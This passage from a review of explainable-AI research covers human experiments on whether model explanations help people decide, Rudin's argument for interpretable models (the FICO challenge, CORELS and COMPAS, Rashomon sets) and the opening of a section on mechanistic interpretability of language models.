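The main objection, which also led Hooker to retrain, is that the model was never trained on texts like these. A review with its key words missing may be ungrammatical nonsense, and a handful of isolated words is not a review. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the model's response may then depend on things other than the missing evidence, and that the resulting explanation therefore does not mean what people expect. Replacing words with a special "mask" symbol has the same problem if that symbol did not appear in the model's training data for the task.

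In the example, some of the drop from 0.90 to 0.35 may be a reaction to broken sentences. One partial check is to delete the same number of words at random. If the probability then falls to 0.70, broken sentences could account for 0.20 of the 0.55 drop. However, random deletions may also remove some evidence or break the sentences in different places. Training a new model on shortened reviews would make them familiar to it, but the scores would then describe that model instead of the one that made the prediction.

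## Testing explanations on people, 2017–2025

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still be useless to a loan officer who can't follow it, or who approves the same bad loans after reading it. Tests that delete words or randomise a network can't detect this because they involve no readers. From about 2017, researchers ran controlled experiments to find out whether explanations helped people predict a model's output, rely on the model when it was right and notice when it was wrong. Most of these experiments used simple tasks and non-expert participants, which places them at the middle of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

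### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

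The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new ones, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

where m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the participant's guess at that prediction, and uₐ is the participant's own estimate of the price.

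People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst. But the two-feature group followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights had the information to spot this, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same result.

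In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. Somebody who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model again had no significant advantage over the eight-feature black box, but this time people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

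Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd floor plan. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw no warning, those shown the weights again did worse than those who weren't, but the warning essentially eliminated the difference.

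The experiments don't rule out using readable models to find faults. The researchers designed a case the model would get wrong by reading its weights and noticing how much it added to the price for a bathroom. Like the doctors who examined the pneumonia model, they had time to search for a weakness, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A warning can help people in that position, but someone has to identify the cases that need one.

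### What slows a reader down

Researchers had long used the number of rules as a proxy for how understandable a model is. Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested this and other proxies in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Participants read rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens, a setting chosen so that they could not rely on what they already knew. They used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one the system had made, or decide whether the system's recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

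The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take a long break partway through. They varied the length of the rules, the number of times a condition reappeared, and the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that a reader has to treat as a unit.

Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, while each extra line added about one second. Repeating a condition made little difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A program that shortens a rule list by inventing new terms could therefore make the list slower to use, even though the list would score better on the usual proxy.

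None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. But people made the most mistakes, and were slowest or nearly slowest, on questions about whether a change in the facts would change the answer. An applicant refused a loan has to answer that kind of question when deciding what to do next.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people similar tasks with models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

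### Predicting what a model will do

The aliens' rules were the whole model, but most explanations of a neural network each cover one prediction, so it is harder to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's next output. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so participants who see the explanation of a case can read off the output. If the model is usually right, they can also do well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.

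Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent both by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions and never explaining the prediction that participants had to guess. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

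In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the model's original output.

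The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same prediction for similar inputs. The prototype method, which uses its own network, shows the most similar typical case. The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method shows the explanations from LIME and the other three methods together. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they received explanations. The first two columns group the answers one way, and the last two group the same answers another way.

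| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on the income records and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test. Chance alone would make about one in 20 look significant, so both results need repeating. The study was also small and could have missed real improvements, since most margins of error were around nine or ten points.

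An explanation of one prediction may not apply to the next. In one case, Anchor explained a positive prediction by the presence of the word "bittersweet" in a review. The altered review had "teary" instead, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and gave students no information about the new prediction, which was negative.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. The composite was among the highest rated, although it did not clearly help. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. Researchers who only ask people whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it works.

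### From predicting to deciding

People rarely need to predict a model's output for its own sake. A loan officer, for example, has to decide whether to lend. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from tasks where people predict a model's output also hold when people make decisions.

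Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. One group of 183 predicted whether an AI would classify fat as more than a certain share of the nutrients. Another 102 people decided for themselves whether fat exceeded that share: 18 without help, 19 with the AI's recommendation, and 65 with a recommendation and an explanation. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer 75% of the time. For half of the meals, its explanation was four photographs of meals it classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

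People who had to predict the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, photographs or lists. People who judged the meals themselves also did about equally well with both when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. Yet most of them preferred the lists and trusted them more. A designer who relied on the prediction scores, or on the preferences of people doing the real task, would have missed the advantage of the photographs.

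This experiment was also one of the clearer successes for explanations. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. Even with both, they did no better than the AI would have done alone.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that in nearly all of them the AI alone had done better than people using it. (Gagan Bansal, the lead author, is not the Bansal of the simulation study.) In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score, even a misleading explanation.

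Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each version of each task had about 100 participants. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted.

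| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People with highlighted words as well | 88% |

On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations never helped significantly more than the confidence score. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

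No program could produce good explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short, plausible argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. These arguments had nothing to do with how the AI had reached its answer. People unsurprisingly found them persuasive, but that result is weak evidence about faithful explanations. The result for the beer reviews is stronger evidence, because LIME is at least designed to describe the model.

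The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical of the AI. When the AI was unsure, their "adaptive" explanation highlighted the evidence for both answers. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Other experiments had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reported that an AI's predictions tended to help people choose between two options, but that explaining the predictions had no specific benefit. Explanations written by language models may have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations relied on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and were no more accurate overall.

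### Data scientists and their tools

Most of these participants knew little about machine learning. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) instead studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave each one a dataset on income, a trained model and one of two tools. Six used an additive model like the one for pneumonia, with a graph for each feature, and five used SHAP to explain a collection of decision trees.

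The researchers planted or pointed to six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at that age. Rich Caruana, a co-author, had found a similar fault in the pneumonia data by reading a graph, but only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. One of them said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

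On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Because no participants looked for the problems without a tool, the study can't show whether the tools helped or hindered them.

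In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others but rated it about as ready for use. Few people in either group voiced suspicions about the data or the model, and about two thirds of all respondents leaned towards using the model.

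People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, found the task easier, and were more likely to doubt the model when the charts were nonsense. This supports readable models, though the two groups had different models as well as different charts.

### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their measure was Hedges' g, which is roughly

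g = (score of people with AI − comparison score) / s

where s is the typical spread of individual scores. When the comparison was people working alone, g was 0.64, a fairly large benefit. When it was whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, g was −0.23. In other words, the AI usually helped people, but it would have been better on average to leave the task to the stronger of the two.

Providing explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. It mattered more whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments with the same design, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to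 overrule the AI.

The analysis recommended that researchers pay less attention to explanations. That may go too far, because it grouped every kind of explanation together and the results varied enormously between experiments. Photographs of similar meals and highlighted words, for example, could have opposite effects that cancel out in the average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear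 difference.

This may be because feedback teaches people which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But no experiment in the collection randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the papers with feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also not enough by itself, since Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the confidence score.

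### When explanations helped

Explanations seem to work best when people can check the AI's answer against something they can see or already know. In the meals experiment, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the meal with the four supposedly similar ones could see the mistake. On the book reviews, Bansal's one exception, highlighted words improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but most people could judge those reviews correctly without help.

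Highlighted words are a poor way to check an AI's answer when they show only the evidence for it. A reader who stops at a highlighted compliment in the first sentence may miss the complaint at the end. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a similar result from an income prediction task, in which feature-based explanations tended to make people rely more on the AI when it was wrong.

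Even when people can check an answer, they may not make the effort. Participants in the meals experiment could have checked the ingredient lists, one of which named avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people found the lists tiring and just accepted the recommendation. They pointed to an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people made their best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants in the third apartment experiment also had to answer first, and the clear models did no harm there.

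*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the right kind of help may also vary with the task. A hospital would therefore have to test whether explanations help its doctors on its own cases, including some that the AI gets wrong.

### How many papers test explanations on people?

Very few explainable AI papers appear to report testing explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, including 253 whose titles or abstracts suggested that people had evaluated something. They read those 253 and found 128 that reported a human study, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

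The figure depends heavily on the second search, which kept a paper only if a word such as "human" or "user" came almost directly before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study" or "participants". Bansal's abstract mentions "user studies", and Buçinca's mentions "two online experiments". Judging by these abstracts, both papers would have passed the first search but failed the second, and would have been counted as having no human evaluation. The researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers, so 128 is a minimum.

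The total is also too broad because it includes papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which other scientists can check directly. Suh and colleagues thought these papers were a small minority. They also argued that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share of papers with human studies would be only 7%.

Smaller surveys in which researchers read every paper found higher rates of user testing. Suh's team cites two of them. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had tested an explanation with users. Wells and Bednarz found tests with users in eight of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error. The 0.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often researchers test new explanation methods on people, but in all three counts, most papers included no such test.

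The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Some relied on two or three experts.

Cost is one reason for this, but it depends on which participants a study needs. The first apartment experiment paid 1,250 people $2.50 each, or $3,125 before any fees. Many laboratories can afford that, but the same money would buy very little of a cardiologist's time. Kaur and colleagues add that such studies require knowledge of both the mathematics and the design of experiments with people, and that the task must be realistic without taking much more than an hour.

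Human studies are also slow. A program can calculate a proxy measure for hundreds of versions of a method while a researcher is still recruiting participants. Buçinca and her co-authors showed that simplified tasks can mislead, but acknowledged that insisting on realistic tasks might slow the field down. They wanted quicker tests that would predict the results of realistic ones.

Reviewers have seldom insisted on testing explanations with people. Lage and colleagues observed that researchers commonly defended an explanation by saying it made sense to a reader, and that this was evidently enough for publication. In many of the papers in Suh's sample that reported no such test, researchers treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language. In others, they called their method explainable by design and concluded that it needed no test.

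Some researchers object that participants are biased and that a representative group is hard to find. Suh's team replied that the same is true of the datasets everyone uses to measure accuracy. They also compared explanations to drugs, which companies may not sell on the basis of a convincing theory alone. LeCun had used the same comparison in 2017 to argue that testing matters more than explanation.

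## The case for models simple enough to need no separate explanation, 2018–2026

Cynthia Rudin, whose group had developed readable rule lists, argued in 2018 that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions such as granting loans or parole. If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, people can use it without relying on a separate explanation that may not be faithful to the model. Rudin's case rested mainly on faithfulness and accuracy, because most of the experiments showing how little explanations helped people had not yet been done. That year, Rudin and five colleagues tried the idea on real loan records in a competition.

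### The FICO challenge

FICO (2018) announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April. Entrants had to predict which applicants were bad risks, using the loan records that later appeared in IBM's tutorial. FICO also wanted predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features rose, so that a longer credit history, for example, could not count against an applicant.

Rudin's team, based mostly at Duke University, decided against a black box because each of the 23 features already had a clear meaning. An image classifier has to build useful features out of pixels, but here the credit bureau had built them, and the team expected most methods to perform about equally well. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the team's entry, which works like a scorecard.

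The model first turns each feature into points, with more points meaning more risk. Every applicant with a recorded risk estimate starts at −1.094 points for that feature. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768 points, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748, and below 64 another 0.782. Applicant 1272, with an estimate of 65, therefore gets 1.017 points, and applicant 8, with 82, gets −1.094. The training procedure prevents the added amounts from being negative, so a higher estimate never raises the predicted risk.

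The team sorted the features into ten groups, such as the three that concern the length of a credit history. Each group k produces its own probability of default, and the model combines the ten:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ))

r = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ)

Here fₚ(xₚ) is the number of points for feature p, bₖ and b are constants, and αₖ is the weight of the group, which cannot be negative. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Users could click through the whole calculation in an online display.

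Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) made a fuller comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, training other models both on the original features and on the stepped versions that the scorecard uses. The table gives some of the results on held-out records.

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, stepped features |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer scorecard | – | 73.8% |
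| The same scorecard without groups | – | 73.6% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (many small trees added together) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4% | 72.2% |

The scorecard's lead over XGBoost is too small to matter, since accuracy varied by about two points from one test group to another. How the features were prepared made a bigger difference than whether the model was readable or a black box. One likely reason is that the original records code missing values as −7, −8 and −9, which a model may treat as very low figures.

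The Duke team had a stake in the result, and Rudin has complained that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. But in IBM's tutorial, a weighted sum also did about as well on these records as a small neural network.

FICO scored the entries on how useful their explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and on how long the explanations took to read. According to DQINDIA's *FICO Announces Winners of Inaugural xML Challenge*, Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei of IBM won the $5,000 first prize, and a team from New York University came second. Duke received a Recognition Award and $3,000 for going beyond FICO's expectations.

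Later accounts of the competition focus on one team that refused to build a black box. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* describes that team as not following the rules, and Rudin wrote that FICO had told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards. The team's 2018 paper gives a milder account, in which the guidelines asked for explanations but did not necessarily ask for a model that people could read as a whole.

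IBM's winning entry also seems to have been readable. In the 2021 lecture *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin described it as six questions with an accuracy of 71.8%. This makes Duke's choice less unusual but strengthens the case for readable models. It is also hard to reconcile with FICO's announcement that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

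### Can a post-hoc explanation be faithful?

Rudin's 2019 journal article starts from the claim that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful. If an explanation reproduced everything a black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin concluded that people could then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

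This is right about surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model, and even a surrogate that always gave the same outputs as the model might reach them differently. But some of what post-hoc methods report, such as a counterfactual, can be exactly true.

In another example from the Duke entry, the software reported for one applicant that the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people in the records who have a risk estimate of 63 or less and card balances of at least 73% of their limits. The software finds such rules from the model's predictions alone, so it would work just as well on a black box. Chen and colleagues called these rules summaries because they describe a pattern in the predictions without showing how the model makes them.

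Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer. In one of the article's examples, an image classifier's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute", so the map can't explain why the classifier chose the dog. A loan applicant may be given a counterfactual explanation that they would have been approved with $5,000 less debt, when finding a better-paid job would have been easier for them. The lender usually doesn't know which change is easier, and the applicant may not know until they try.

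People also need to combine a prediction with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspected that many don't know the score leaves it out. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission.

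Short models also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three answers, it is about 3%. Not every mistake changes the result, but Rudin cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. A faithful explanation of the score would have helped only if someone had noticed the wrong answer.

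### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin claimed that there is often no significant difference in performance between simple and complex models on structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records, once someone has prepared the data well. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and trying again.

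*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018), by the IBM team that won FICO's prize, describes a program that looks for the most accurate set of rules within a fixed limit on the number of rules and conditions. The program starts with a few rules and repeatedly searches for another that would reduce the errors, so it doesn't have to list every possible rule.

They compared it with random forests on 15 public datasets. The forest was more accurate on ten and the rules on five. The forest led by more than one percentage point on seven datasets, and its largest lead was 3.6 points, on the heart disease and radar signal datasets. The rules' largest lead was 9.4 points, on a chemical dataset, but a single decision tree also beat the forest there, which suggests that the forest was badly tuned.

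When Dash and colleagues chose rules for accuracy, they sometimes gave up much of the simplicity that made rules attractive. Their program used an average of 4.5 rules and conditions in total to predict diabetes, but 88 to predict income from census records, which is more than most people would read before using the model.

The loss of accuracy from using a readable model therefore tends to be small on this kind of data, but it is not always zero. Whether a small loss matters depends on the decision. A two-point difference, like the one between the IBM and Duke entries, means 200 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 applicants. A bank might accept that in return for a model its staff can check, but a hospital might not if the errors were missed cancers.

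### CORELS and the COMPAS score

A short rule list may predict badly because no good list exists or because the program failed to find one. With older programs, users could not know which, because the programs added one rule at a time and never went back to check all the alternatives. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best list and proves that it is the best.

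CORELS looks for the list d that minimises

R(d) = (share of training cases that d gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in d)

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including.

There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists from the top and abandons any beginning that can't lead to a better list than the best found so far. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, for a score of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 36% of all cases. Later rules apply only to cases the first two don't cover, so they can't undo those mistakes. Every list that starts this way will score at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so the program can discard them all without evaluating them.

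CORELS also rejects any rule that applies to too few people to offset the penalty for adding it. If several lists begin with the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the most accurate beginning. Once it has examined or ruled out every list, the best one found must be optimal. On the datasets in the paper, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and finished proving it optimal within about ten minutes.

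The proof covers only the training data and lists built from the conditions the program received. A different kind of model, or the same kind of list with better features, might still do better.

For defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS found this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
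- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS's lists were right on 66.5% of held-out cases, and COMPAS was right on 66.0%. Angelino and colleagues also reported that the lists matched random forests. On this evidence, a court is mistaken if it pays for COMPAS because it believes the tool's 130 questions make it more accurate.

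The comparison is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and Rudin thought, based on its documentation, that it would be fairly easy to understand if its owner published it. Neither method is accurate enough to recommend, since both are wrong about one defendant in three.

Anyone reading the list can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no earlier offences, and a defence lawyer could object to that in court. Angelino and colleagues themselves warned against using such lists to set policy, because the lists do not account for causes and give equal weight to wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone.

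### Why a simple model might be there to find

Rudin offered a mathematical reason to expect good simple models in many fields. Breiman had observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that come close to the best:

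{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where F is the family of models under consideration, L is a model's error, f* is the best model in the family, and ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept. If this set is large and varied, Rudin argued, it probably includes a model that people can read.

A simplified calculation shows why a larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose a family contains 1,000 simple models, and each has an independent chance p of being in the set, with p higher for larger sets. The probability that at least one is in the set is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p is 0.5%, this is over 99%, but if p is 0.01%, it is below 10%. Real models are not distributed at random, so a set could contain millions of complicated models and no simple one. Rudin presented the link between the set's size and simple models as a theory still to be confirmed.

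Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, studied the share of a family of models that belongs to the Rashomon set. Where that share was large, different learning algorithms tended to perform about equally well. This gives researchers a quick clue, because they can run several standard algorithms and treat close scores as a reason to look harder for a simple model. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, listed every nearly optimal sparse tree so that an expert could choose among them.

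*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova, Chen and colleagues, linked noise in the outcomes to the size of the set of models that perform about equally well. Whether somebody repays a loan or gets arrested depends on many things that records don't contain, so complex models have little extra signal to use. This may be why readable models do so well on credit and criminal records. It also suggests that they are less likely to do as well in tasks such as recognising objects, where the image almost fully determines the right answer.

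Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally good models, since a doctor or banker can pick the one that makes most sense to them. Murdoch and colleagues, who wanted interpretations to stay stable when the data or model changes, saw this variety as a warning. It is also a problem for the people being judged. The past applicant in IBM's tutorial would have got a loan under the two rules but not under the neural network, although the rules and the network are almost equally accurate. Choosing the rules because they are easier to read settles that applicant's case without showing that the decision is right.

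### Images, long models and language

Rudin accepted that rules and scorecards make no sense for photographs, because a condition on a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's group instead built neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, the network might match the bird's head to the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and its throat to the throat of another. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the group derived them from.

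The comparisons are part of the calculation, so the explanation is faithful in a way that a saliency map may not be. But ordinary network layers still determine what counts as similar. A user can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether the match depended on colour, outline or lighting. Rudin counts a model as interpretable if its form is constrained to be useful to someone or to respect knowledge of the field. That definition includes these networks, but they are much harder to check than a list of four rules.

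Lipton's objection, that large transparent models are also unreadable, applies even to structured data. Rudin replies that a long model can still give short explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. Any one condition that a refused applicant met is a complete and true reason for the refusal, so they need to see only that one. It may not tell them how to get the loan, because they may meet other conditions too, and it doesn't help an auditor, who has to read them all.

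In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether people understand supposedly readable models better than black boxes. They used models from two areas of public policy and asked people to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which agrees with Rudin. But people did not understand the readable models any better, possibly because extra information about a model confused them. The earlier experiments with apartment prices had similar results.

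A confusing scorecard still has the advantage of faithfulness, since it shows what the model computes, but a bank can't assume its staff understand a model just because researchers class it as transparent. Chen, Li and colleagues, who compared interpretation methods to medical instruments, held that people should evaluate built-in explanations the same way as those added afterwards. FICO's experts judged the Duke display, but their judgment doesn't establish whether loan officers made better decisions with it.

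Rudin proposed two rules for governments. The stricter rule would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin acknowledged that applying this rule too widely might drive companies away from useful work, and that companies earn money from keeping their models secret. The milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The evidence supports the milder rule better, because that rule does not assume how the comparison will turn out. It would make companies try a readable model and let others see what the black box adds.

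Neither rule would have much effect on large language models, because nobody has a readable equivalent to compare them with. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer readable models where these are feasible, but acknowledged in 2026 that many modern models, including language models, "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools. This concession applies to tasks that need such a model, so a bank that used one to score the 23 figures in a credit record would still have to explain why it had not used a scorecard.

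## Explaining language models: circuits and written reasoning, 2020–2026

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Nobody can rewrite one as a scorecard, and SHAP scores for each word of a prompt would reveal little about how the model produced its answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to trace the computation inside the network. Others have relied on the readable reasoning that many models write before they answer.

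### A second community

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of blog posts about image classifiers. Researchers mainly used saliency maps to explain such networks, but tests like Adebayo's had made many of them sceptical of the method. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from this work. Circuits are small groups of connected parts that carry out one task. Several of the researchers on the series then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 they compared their work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

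The term soon lost its precise meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that looks inside a network, causal or not;
- any research by members of the mechanistic community;
- all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

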